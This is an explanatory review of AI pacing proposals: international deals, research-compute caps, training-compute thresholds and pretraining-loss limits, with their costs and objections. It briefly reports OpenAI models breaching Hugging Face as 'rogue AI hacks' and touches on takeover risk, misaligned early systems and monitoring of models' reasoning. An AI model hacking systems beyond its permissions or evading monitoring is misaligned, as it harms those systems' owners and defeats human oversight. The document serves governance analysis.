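The AI Futures Project became known for "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario in which a race between AI companies ends in disaster. In July 2026 it published *Plan A*, a scenario that ends well. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. The group recommends this course but does not predict that governments will take it.

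Unlike MIRI's halt, Plan A lets the world's stock of chips keep growing, quickly at first, inside data centres that both governments can inspect. It instead limits how capable the models may become, under a joint ceiling that the two countries raise together. Regulators try to make most of the improvement come from larger training runs, because new algorithms are harder to track. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the companies then pause in the mid-2030s, when the models are at about the level of the most brilliant humans. They keep these models in secure data centres and use them to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably want what people want them to. The blog's author wrote parts of Plan A, so this is a friendly account.

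Astral Codex Ten gives three main reasons not to wait as long as MIRI would: the agreement could collapse, a hidden project could catch up, and cheaper chips and better algorithms would eventually let an ordinary university do dangerous training. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement might fail too, but they think alignment could take decades to solve, and an agreement designed to last can always end early. The choice between the plans depends heavily on whether the treaty would last until alignment is solved.

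### Moving compute from research to customers

Neither international plan is close to adoption. After the employees' open letter in July, the AI Futures Project turned to rules that the United States could apply to its own companies. Lifland and colleagues propose options ranging from a temporary pause, in which companies would have to spend all their compute on outside customers, to a limit on the risk a company may create, such as less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. That could still add up to about 11% over a year. They consider a risk limit the best system in principle but doubt that governments could run it well any time soon.

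An easier option is to require a company to reserve minimum shares of its compute, perhaps 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety work. If both minimums applied in full, the company would have 5% left for everything else. Auditors would check only that the company published all the code and results from its safety work, with limited exceptions, so they would not have to decide whether a project really counted as safety research. A company that used the safety share to make its models more capable would be giving the improvements away to its competitors. The government would measure the most capable models and raise or lower the minimums accordingly.

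Lifland and colleagues also suggest restricting which models can do AI research. For instance, a company might use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow the feedback from one generation of AI to the next without limiting the number of chips.

In November, Dean and Larsen proposed capping the research share directly. Their cap covers "capabilities" compute, which includes any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. Training runs, experiments, the preparation of training data and the company's own AI agents all count when they contribute to this. So does compute spent answering customers if the company later trains on the conversations. Dean and Larsen illustrate the effect with an invented company, whose reports outside auditors would check:

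| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities work | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers, without training on the results | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Suppose the company has a million H100-equivalents and cuts the number its capabilities researchers use by 70%, from 660,000 to 200,000. Of the 460,000 chips this frees, 320,000 go to customers, 70,000 to classifiers and 70,000 to other research. The company keeps every chip running and can earn money from most of those it has moved.

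A developer under a cap on total compute could still train very large models. With 200,000 H100s, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about two weeks, but researchers would have no chips for experiments during that time. The cap makes them choose between a big run and many small experiments, whereas a threshold for single runs would not limit the small experiments.

Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities work is hard to define. A tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning, for example, could make the model both safer and more capable. Their broad definition would count it as capabilities work, which closes a loophole but penalises some useful safety research.

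### Would a 15% cap buy a year?

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research even faster. The AI Futures Project has a forecasting model for this process, and its treatment of a sudden cut in compute helps explain why a cap would cause such a delay.

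The model treats AI progress as one long training run. E is the effective compute that has gone into a company's best model so far, T is the FLOP the company spends on training each year, and S is its software efficiency, or how much it gets out of each FLOP. E grows by T × S a year, so its growth rate is g = TS/E. If the company cuts all its research compute by a factor of k, T and g both fall by k. But the company keeps its existing models and knowledge, and its software continues to improve, so g then recovers somewhat, until E is growing at the same rate as S.

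It does not recover fully, because software also improves more slowly when researchers can run fewer experiments. Suppose that research effort falls by a factor r, and that improvements become harder to find as software gets better, in proportion to S^β. Progress then settles at a rate N times slower than without the cut:

N = r^(1/(1+β)) × k^(β/(1+β))

The slowdown is only r when β is close to zero and good ideas stay easy to find, but it approaches k when β is very large. An earlier version of the model assumed that ten times the experiment compute would raise research effort 2.5-fold. With those values (k = 10, r = 2.5) and an illustrative β of 1, progress is five times slower. Simulations with the newer model give a slowdown of about six times for a tenfold cut, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

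Going from 66% to 15% is a 4.4-fold cut. The same illustrative values then give r = 1.8 and N = 2.8, so six months' worth of progress would take about 17 months, a delay of nearly a year. If the company instead had a year of normal progress left before the explosion, the delay would be almost two years.

This calculation unrealistically holds compute constant after the cut. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. If its compute grew as fast, 15% of the total after one year would equal 60% of the original total, almost as much as the 66% it used for capabilities before the cap. Capabilities compute would return to its old level in about 13 months, or about 19 months if total compute grew 2.6-fold a year, Epoch AI's figure for total compute capacity. So a delay of roughly a year seems a reasonable estimate, but a fixed percentage would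 not limit capabilities research for long. Regulators would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit the number of chips.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a different model, in which the growth rate of compute matters more than the amount. It measures capability by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and if compute grows half as fast, task length does too. In this model, a one-off cut would delay progress but not change its pace afterwards. The paper found the predicted relationship between training compute and task length in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. This is useful evidence about training, but it doesn't show that research into better algorithms depends on compute in the same way.

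The AI Futures Project's model has other weak points. Its estimate of how much researchers depend on experiments comes partly from asking AI researchers. The model also assumes a company cuts training, experiments and AI agents equally, while a real company would presumably cut its least useful work first and lose less. On the other hand, it assumes a company can keep improving one system forever. Real developers sometimes have to start again from scratch, which would take much longer with fewer chips.

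Perhaps the most important assumption is that clever AI researchers cannot make up for missing experiments. The research group Forethought examines this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, using a standard formula from economics. With equal weights for compute and labour, it is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is the amount of AI labour, and ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. If ρ = −0.2 and compute stays at 1, progress can never be more than 32 times faster, however many AI researchers the company adds. That ceiling falls in proportion to compute, so cutting compute by a factor of 4.4 would lower it to about seven. If ρ is zero or higher, there is no ceiling. Dean and Larsen's cap partly guards against this problem because AI researchers need chips too, and the chips they use for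 capabilities work count towards the 15%. But each researcher could still become more productive without using more compute, and the cap would then slow progress less than the estimate suggests.

### Software overhang

Governments could try to slow AI more simply, by delaying large training runs without restricting experiments. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that this would create a "software overhang", a stock of better algorithms not yet used in a large run. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a run of 10^26 FLOP delayed by two years would achieve as much as a run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. Capabilities would jump as soon as regulators approved the run. In the meantime, a foreign government could steal the unused algorithms, or they could spread to competitors in other ways.

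Final training runs take only a small share of research spending, so delaying one would leave a company with most of its capacity for experiments. It could even run experiments on the chips it had reserved for the delayed run. Lifland therefore wants to restrict research compute as well.

This leaves another overhang, in hardware. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses the word for any situation in which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to. Dean and Larsen's proposal fits that description quite well. The chips that serve customers under a cap can go back to research when the cap ends, and by then there would be more of them. Raising research's share of compute from 15% back to 66% would give researchers 4.4 times as much compute almost at once.

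Plan A has the same problem on a much larger scale, according to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. The stock of compute in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, an explosion that would otherwise have taken a year would take about two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would take less than a day. Anyone who broke the deal could also use the published algorithms that regulators had banned.

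Plan A would deter cheating by leaving each country able to destroy the other's data centres. Forethought doubts that a government would detect cheating in time and then destroy most of the world's AI industry, including its own. It leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly, partly because governments could add chips later but would find it very hard to get rid of them. The drawback is that hidden projects could get hold of leaked algorithms much more easily than data centres. Larger models that reason in readable text may also be safer than smaller ones whose reasoning nobody can follow, which favours Plan A's approach.

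Some people see the hardware problem as a reason to build powerful AI soon, before more chips pile up. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI staff, disagrees. It points out that hardware can become available even without a pause. When a company finishes training a model that takes less compute to run than to train, it can use the same chips to run many copies. This is a good argument against rushing, but it doesn't remove the danger of a pause that ends suddenly.

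### Lost benefits and Amodei's objection

Slowing AI would delay any benefits it brings. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, cites faster economic growth and new cures for diseases, and in August 2026 it found only limited evidence that automating part of AI research had made capabilities grow faster. It therefore opposes slowing down in advance. IFP proposes that governments first define which kinds of automated research would be dangerous, and move compute away from companies only if they do that research. The compute would go to customers, new applications and safety research, much as in Dean and Larsen's plan.

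A conditional rule like this avoids unnecessary delay if the danger never appears, but it works only if someone notices in time that a company has crossed a line. Scher and colleagues would reply that nobody has reliable methods for predicting dangerous capabilities, so governments should stop development well before it reaches them. Lifland and colleagues take a position in between. They would start with fixed shares and adjust them as measurements improved.

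Supporters of Plan A also deny that a slower pace would mean stagnation. Astral Codex Ten predicts economic growth of more than 100% a year under the plan and a cure for cancer by 2035. These figures depend on the scenario's very optimistic assumptions about what AI can do. If AI turns out to be less powerful, the plan will bring smaller benefits, but there will also be less reason to slow AI down. The argument is weaker for MIRI's plan, which would keep general AI at roughly its present level during the halt. In Dean and Larsen's example, the benefit is more modest. Customers would have to wait for better models but would get more than twice as much compute for using the current ones.

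Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Yet he says the industry must slow down at this stage, and he wants a law with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Anthropic, which he runs, would lose a lot of business in a halt, though speed limits would restrict it too.

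MIRI agrees with part of this. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause without China would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, so they insist on a global agreement. But Lifland and colleagues think that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less advanced algorithms to steal. MIRI and Anthropic disagree more deeply about safety. Anthropic hopes that AI systems will do much of the work of aligning their successors. Scher and colleagues consider that an irresponsible gamble, because the early systems might be too weak to solve the problem or might be misaligned.

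A cap would also need a legal basis. Lifland and colleagues wrote that the US government could already make companies slow down with little preparation. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that no federal statute explicitly mentions compute allocation or limits on training. The reader argued that the Defense Production Act exists to make factories produce more, and that using it to make data centres do less research would invite a legal challenge. Writing a regulation often takes one to two years even when an agency has clear authority. The objection is only one commenter's analysis, and Congress can act much faster in an emergency. But a cap that starts in January 2027 would almost certainly have to be voluntary, and Dean and Larsen suggest that companies begin publishing verified figures before any law requires it. They think the year gained would probably be too short to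 prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to negotiate something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's halt.

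## The case that training compute is a failing measure of risk

MIRI's ban and the American and European laws all set a threshold, in FLOP, above which a training run needs special attention. Sceptics argue that any fixed threshold will sooner or later miss dangerous models, because developers keep finding ways to make models more capable without making the training run bigger.

Compute thresholds made more sense when pretraining was nearly all of training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued for them partly on the grounds that training compute indicates a model's loss (its error in predicting text), capabilities and risks. According to Caputo (2025), regulators in that period could track the leading companies by their chip and energy use and roughly forecast what a training run would produce.

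Critics in 2024 already found it surprising that companies' safety policies and the first laws treated the size of a training run as a guide to how much harm a model could do, since newer, smaller models kept overtaking older, larger ones. They also worried that a government with limited staff would have less time for the harm existing systems do if it concentrated on the largest future models. Training has become much more complicated since then, and one leading developer has published figures about its own runs.

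### What a FLOP count leaves out

In 2025, Epoch AI and writers from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter described three problems with compute-based rules. One is that the rules add up every operation in pretraining and later training, although some operations improve capability much more than others. The main example is o1, an OpenAI model that learned to work through problems step by step before answering. OpenAI probably built it on GPT-4o, with extra training that took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in a standard mathematics test. Epoch AI thinks using the same compute for more pretraining would have achieved almost nothing.

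Some of this gain came from letting o1 use more compute on each answer, and OpenAI has not confirmed the figures for training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made a similar jump, from 10% to 71% on a school mathematics competition, after 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning that took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. A regulator who looked only at total FLOP would have seen little change in either case.

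These gains may not keep requiring so little compute. Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning compute was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. If reinforcement learning starts at a tenth of pretraining compute and grows that fast, it will catch up within about half a year and then make up a large part of the total. Epoch AI expects total training compute to become a worse guide to capability if reinforcement learning remains as effective at the larger scale. Diminishing returns would make the problem less serious.

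Some of the compute behind a model is never counted in its total. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to copy the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to every possible next token, which teaches it more than the right answer alone would. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute. Policies usually count only the student's training run. Developers also use models to write training text for other models, which took about a quarter of the pretraining compute for Microsoft's phi-4. The European rules count the compute used to generate this synthetic data, but Biden's executive order did not. The reward models that grade a model's attempts during reinforcement learning also use a lot of compute, which Epoch AI found that regulators ignored.

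Distillation is partly a problem of how compute is counted. If a company distils one of its own models into a smaller one, the threshold still applies to the original model's training run, and legislators could require developers to add the two runs together. The gap is harder to close when a company trains its model on the public outputs of another company's model, because it then benefits from a large training run that it didn't pay for and doesn't have to report.

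The last problem Epoch AI raises is that a model's capability also depends on what people do with it after training. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, gives a Claude model access to programming tools, which makes it far better at writing software. Users can also let a model spend more compute on each answer. A model that stayed below a threshold during training can therefore become more dangerous later. Tests before release have the same weakness unless the testers correctly guess which tools people will build.

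Epoch AI would still keep compute as one measure, partly because the unit is the same at every company. It is hard to say what a new threshold should be, though, because nobody knows how the different kinds of compute combine to produce capability. If better pretraining methods were the only change, legislators could simply update the threshold now and then.

The recent pace of progress fits this account. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. That was roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. But the same companies were also buying far more chips, so the timing doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from reinforcement learning.

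### Anthropic's disclosure

Developers normally keep the compute behind their models secret, so outsiders rely on estimates. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that these estimates had generally been too high for Claude. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports him as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, some with considerably less. They included models that advanced the frontier. Kaplan gave the same figure that day, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

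McCandlish concludes that compute is a less accurate guide to progress at the frontier than people expected, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. AI now does part of the research on those algorithms, so he thinks capabilities could improve even faster without much larger training runs. He wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a run.

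He also says that relying on the 10^26 threshold left the OpenAI models' breach of Hugging Face in July outside regulation. Pho (2026) likewise reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply. Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote the law, considers that a mistake.

Anthropic called the 10^26 threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. He also admits that publishing the compute figures is a competitive disadvantage. Both points make his advice more credible than most corporate advice on regulation, although a company as large as Anthropic can afford compliance more easily than a small competitor.

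The disclosure covers most of the models, and the largest may not be among them. Vladimir_Nesov, replying to backslashN on LessWrong, thinks that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models probably took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. He reasons that if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 and training has since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 today. These are an outsider's guesses, and McCandlish says such estimates tend to be too high.

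A cheap final run can also depend on a lot of other compute. A run of 10^26 FLOP would make up only about 2% of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026, but Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic's figures are therefore strong evidence against a 10^26 threshold for single runs, but much weaker evidence against limiting a company's research compute.

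International agreements may have a bigger problem. Plan A would publish all new algorithms, on the assumption that governments can monitor every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. The commenter backslashN worries that smaller, unmonitored clusters may already be enough for dangerous use, or soon will be. Another commenter expects hidden projects to be easier than Plan A assumes, which would mean that its planned pause could not last as long.

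### How quickly a threshold erodes

Suppose training becomes *a* times as efficient every year. A capability that takes C₀ FLOP today will take

C(t) = C₀ ÷ a^t

after t years. The compute needed then falls tenfold every 1 ÷ log₁₀(a) years, which gives the following times for three values of *a*:

| Efficiency gain per year | From 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | From 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 3.6 years | 7.3 years |
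| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

The threefold rate is the past trend that Scher and colleagues used for their treaty. The sixfold rate is an assumption about a faster-moving industry. At that rate and with constant chip prices, a run that costs $190 million today would cost $1.9 million in 2.6 years. It would need 100 days on about 290 H100s instead of 29,000, so many more organisations could afford it.

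The lowest rate comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

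An H100 can do 10^19 FLOP in about seven hours. A frontier run may be ten million times larger, so the results may not carry over. Patel and Han suspect that better data matters less for big models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text. Better recipes may matter more, because much of their value comes from keeping very large runs from breaking down or running out of memory. The experiment also leaves out reinforcement learning, so 1.9-fold is probably too low for recent progress as a whole.

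If gains depend on scale, small developers will benefit more slowly than large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts model might be only 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. A small developer could then copy the method and get almost none of the benefit. A rate of progress measured at the frontier would therefore overstate how fast dangerous capabilities spread to people with few chips. But 10^24 FLOP is much closer to the frontier than to the scale of Patel and Han's experiment, so a developer with that much compute would probably get a good part of the gain. Better datasets can also spread quickly, because anyone who obtains one can copy it.

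The rate may be rising as AI takes over more research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated this with extensive access to Anthropic. It estimated that the company's AI research had accelerated over the past year and that AI was responsible for 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The company said in November that it might soon reach that point. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already has. She works at METR but did not work on METR's report. If a sixfold yearly gain began to take only six months, the compute needed for a given capability would fall tenfold in under eight months, which is faster than any legislature is likely to revise its thresholds.

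### Why the largest runs may still matter most

Companies with the most chips benefit from better algorithms too. Suppose training becomes ten times as efficient. A developer with 10^25 FLOP can now do what used to take 10^26, but a competitor with 10^27 can do what would have taken 10^28. The competitor still has a hundredfold advantage, so new capabilities should usually appear first in the models trained with the most compute. This pattern, which Epoch AI expects to continue, is a good reason to keep a compute threshold for choosing which models to examine.

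The erosion formula can also be used to calculate how much warning a regulator has before developers with less compute catch up. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute can match today's leading model in 2.6 years. If it rises threefold a year, this takes 4.2 years. A regulator who sees in the largest models which dangers are coming can use that time to get software repaired or strengthen other defences.

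This helps less with dangers that depend on an absolute level of ability, such as being able to design a pathogen. Once enough people can afford to train a model with that ability, a threshold low enough to cover them all would also cover a lot of harmless work. The warning also doesn't always come. At least two models had exceeded 10^26 FLOP by April 2025, yet some Claude models advanced the frontier in 2026 with less compute, because Anthropic's better methods more than made up for its smaller runs.

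### Lower thresholds and other measures

According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update California's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider how simple each definition is to apply, whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check this. Training FLOP does well on the first two points, which is partly why it has been hard to replace.

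The easiest change is to lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP, as Anthropic recommends. That would match the European threshold and keep the existing method of counting. However, at the rates in the table, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP would fall below the new threshold in only one to four years. Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2026 implies that regulators would also have about three times as many models to deal with.

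Limiting research compute would slow the discovery of better algorithms that make compute thresholds less effective. Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill to do this in California, SB 27, on 8 December 2026. From April 2027, it would cap the share of compute that the largest developers may spend on frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents. It would also make them wait for a set period before using a new model to automate that research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, strongly support it in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026).

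Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a reason to expect such limits to work. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour includes both people and AI. If AI quadruples labour while compute stays the same, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. If the company also quadruples its research compute to keep the extra researchers busy, progress becomes four times as fast. Tadepalli therefore thinks that METR gave AI too much credit for Anthropic's acceleration, and that AI's share is below half after accounting for the additional compute. A tenfold cut in research compute with labour unchanged would slow progress to about 35% of its previous pace. The exponents are one researcher's assumptions, but Tadepalli says his main conclusion doesn't depend on them.

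Regulators would still have to define research compute. Westover and Sheffield (2026) point out in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one that leaves room for safety work and serving customers, and that ignores activities using little compute. They would rather count some harmless activities than miss work that makes models more capable. Even with a good definition, the total measures a company's overall effort without showing which of its models is dangerous. It also misses a small competitor who copies what worked elsewhere and pays for little more than the final training run.

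Governments could instead apply safety rules to companies above a certain size. Epoch AI suggests this as one way to avoid arguments over how to count compute. A company could not escape the rules by distilling its models or keeping each training run small, and the rules could cover every model it trained, including those it never released. Revenue, one measure of size, is also easy for a regulator to check.

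California's $500 million revenue test is not purely company-based, because it applies only to developers that have started training a model above 10^26 FLOP. A rich company whose models all stayed below that line would not count as a frontier developer. SB 27 comes closer to a company-based rule. It covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year, including staff pay, and have trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP. Research spending seems a better test than revenue, since a new company can raise billions before it sells anything. But neither test would cover a small laboratory with a dangerous biological model.

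Capability tests come closest to measuring danger directly. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations that California's government published in November, which would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and could order a shutdown in an emergency or cap the use of AI to develop its successors.

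Testing during training would catch some problems earlier, but a regulator would still need another basis for stopping a run before it starts. Tests are also becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Someone has to decide which models to test thoroughly, and training compute remains an easy way to make that first selection.

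### Limits on pretraining loss

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain pretraining loss until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. Because this limit applies to loss instead of compute, it would not weaken as pretraining became more efficient. A developer who reached the same loss with a tenth of the FLOP would still have to stop there.

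Researchers measure a model's loss by giving it text it did not see in training and recording the probability p it assigns to each correct next token. The loss is the average of −log p, which OpenAI calls "log-perplexity". *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. With natural logarithms, those figures correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the correct token. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to emerge at losses below 0.8, which correspond to probabilities above about 45%.

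He expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. OpenAI's proposal would base the limits on "perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). One possible condition for moving past the first limit is a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

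Those levels may not be far away. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. One recent OpenAI model has a loss of 0.76. Getting from there to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate but nearly three years at the old one. OpenAI published figures for only 13 models, so the recent trend could easily change.

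Kaplan objects mainly that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores well below o3. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. For this purpose, loss is a worse measure than total training FLOP, which at least includes reinforcement learning.

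Kaplan also worries that developers under a limit might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Anthropic warns that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. That would create the same software overhang that Lifland expects from delaying large runs.

Companies' losses are also hard to compare. Models divide text into tokens differently, and Anthropic's use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, as Davidmanheim points out. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the values of −log p add up to 900 for each. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second is inside Pachocki's danger zone. Measuring loss per character would solve this problem, but each company also uses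 its own test text, and OpenAI's comes from its private code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that, according to Kaplan, only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

A developer could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, write that a model could surely be extremely capable without using the letter "Z". Such a model would be worse at predicting ordinary text, so its loss would make it look weaker than it is. Kaplan likewise warns that developers could shift the figure by changing the training mix or the format of the test.

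Pachocki acknowledges several of these problems, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the blindness to progress outside pretraining. He wants limits that also use other measurements, so Kaplan's evidence mostly counts against a simpler version of the proposal. Larsen and colleagues analyse that version, in which, for at least a few months, companies would stop training models with lower loss. They think it would do some good but less than other ways of pacing AI, and they would include loss as one part of a larger system. Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. He has offered to share data with OpenAI.

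## The case that controls on compute reach too far

Some critics would oppose compute controls even if regulators could find every large cluster and stop any run they considered dangerous. They think that much control would be dangerous in the hands of either a government or a few companies. Supporters take this worry seriously. Sastry and colleagues warn that governments could use the same tools to infringe civil liberties, protect powerful companies and entrench authoritarian rule. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of that work by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, adds that "some things are better ungoverned". It also tells readers to be suspicious of the original paper, because several of that paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI.

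### How far a falling threshold would reach

The objection matters more if the controls affect more people. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues could write that only large companies would train models at 10^26 FLOP. But if training becomes three times as efficient every year, the threshold would have to fall to 10^24 FLOP in just over four years to cover the same capabilities. The costs below use October's rental price of $2.74 an hour.

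| Training run (FLOP) | H100s for 100 days | Rental cost | Typical owners of a cluster this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29,000 | $190 million | The largest AI developers and cloud companies |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | $19 million | Smaller cloud companies, well-funded start-ups, national supercomputing centres |
| 10^24 | 290 | $1.9 million | Leading research universities, mid-sized technology companies |
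| 10^23 | 29 | $190,000 | University departments, small AI companies |
| 10^22 | 3 | $19,000 | Single research groups |

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP has a regulator dealing with a few companies it already knows, while lowering it to 10^24 adds universities and ordinary businesses, most of which are doing nothing dangerous. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 chips of roughly the H100's speed and could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in under two months. Stanford University's Marlowe cluster opened with 248 H100s, enough for 10^24 FLOP in about four months. Many researchers share such machines, so nobody is likely to get one for that long, but a group with a grant can rent the same number of chips.

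MIRI's proposed treaty would go further and register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so a laboratory could own two servers freely but would have to register if it bought a third. A single server of eight B200s, a newer chip, amounts to about 18 H100-equivalents, so a university department, hospital or small company that owned one would have to register it and keep it in a monitored facility. The treaty's threshold for requiring approval of training is even lower, at 10^22 FLOP, which three H100s can do in 100 days.

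The register would not affect private homes for now, because four of the fastest gaming cards together have less computing power than one H100. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* also proposes exempting consumer hardware. Alec Muffett, a security engineer, wrote a reply with the same title that unfairly sums up the article as a call to ban big, fast computers. He also wrote that he expected laws limiting computing power at home "quite soon". If a few gaming cards could one day train a dangerous model, a government that still relied on compute thresholds would have a reason to pass such laws.

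### Power over who may compute

In 2023, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made one of the best-known arguments against licensing. He argued that if only approved organisations may build the most capable models, those organisations and the governments that approve them will gain power over everyone else. Other people would have only the access they were given, he thought, and would find it harder to defend themselves if that power were abused.

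Sastry and colleagues accept much of this argument. They wrote in 2024 that control over computation was still fairly widely distributed, and that centralising it would carry serious risks. Governments with concentrated power have often suppressed dissent and made poor economic decisions. An official who can delay a training run could use that power to favour a company that supports the government, or punish one that doesn't. Those decisions would be hard to challenge if the reasons were secret, as they might well be when national security is involved.

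California's SB 27 would cap research compute. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that the bill would let the Governor's Office of Emergency Services pace AI development. The bill covers only the largest developers, but it would still give an office that answers to one elected politician a great deal of influence over a major industry.

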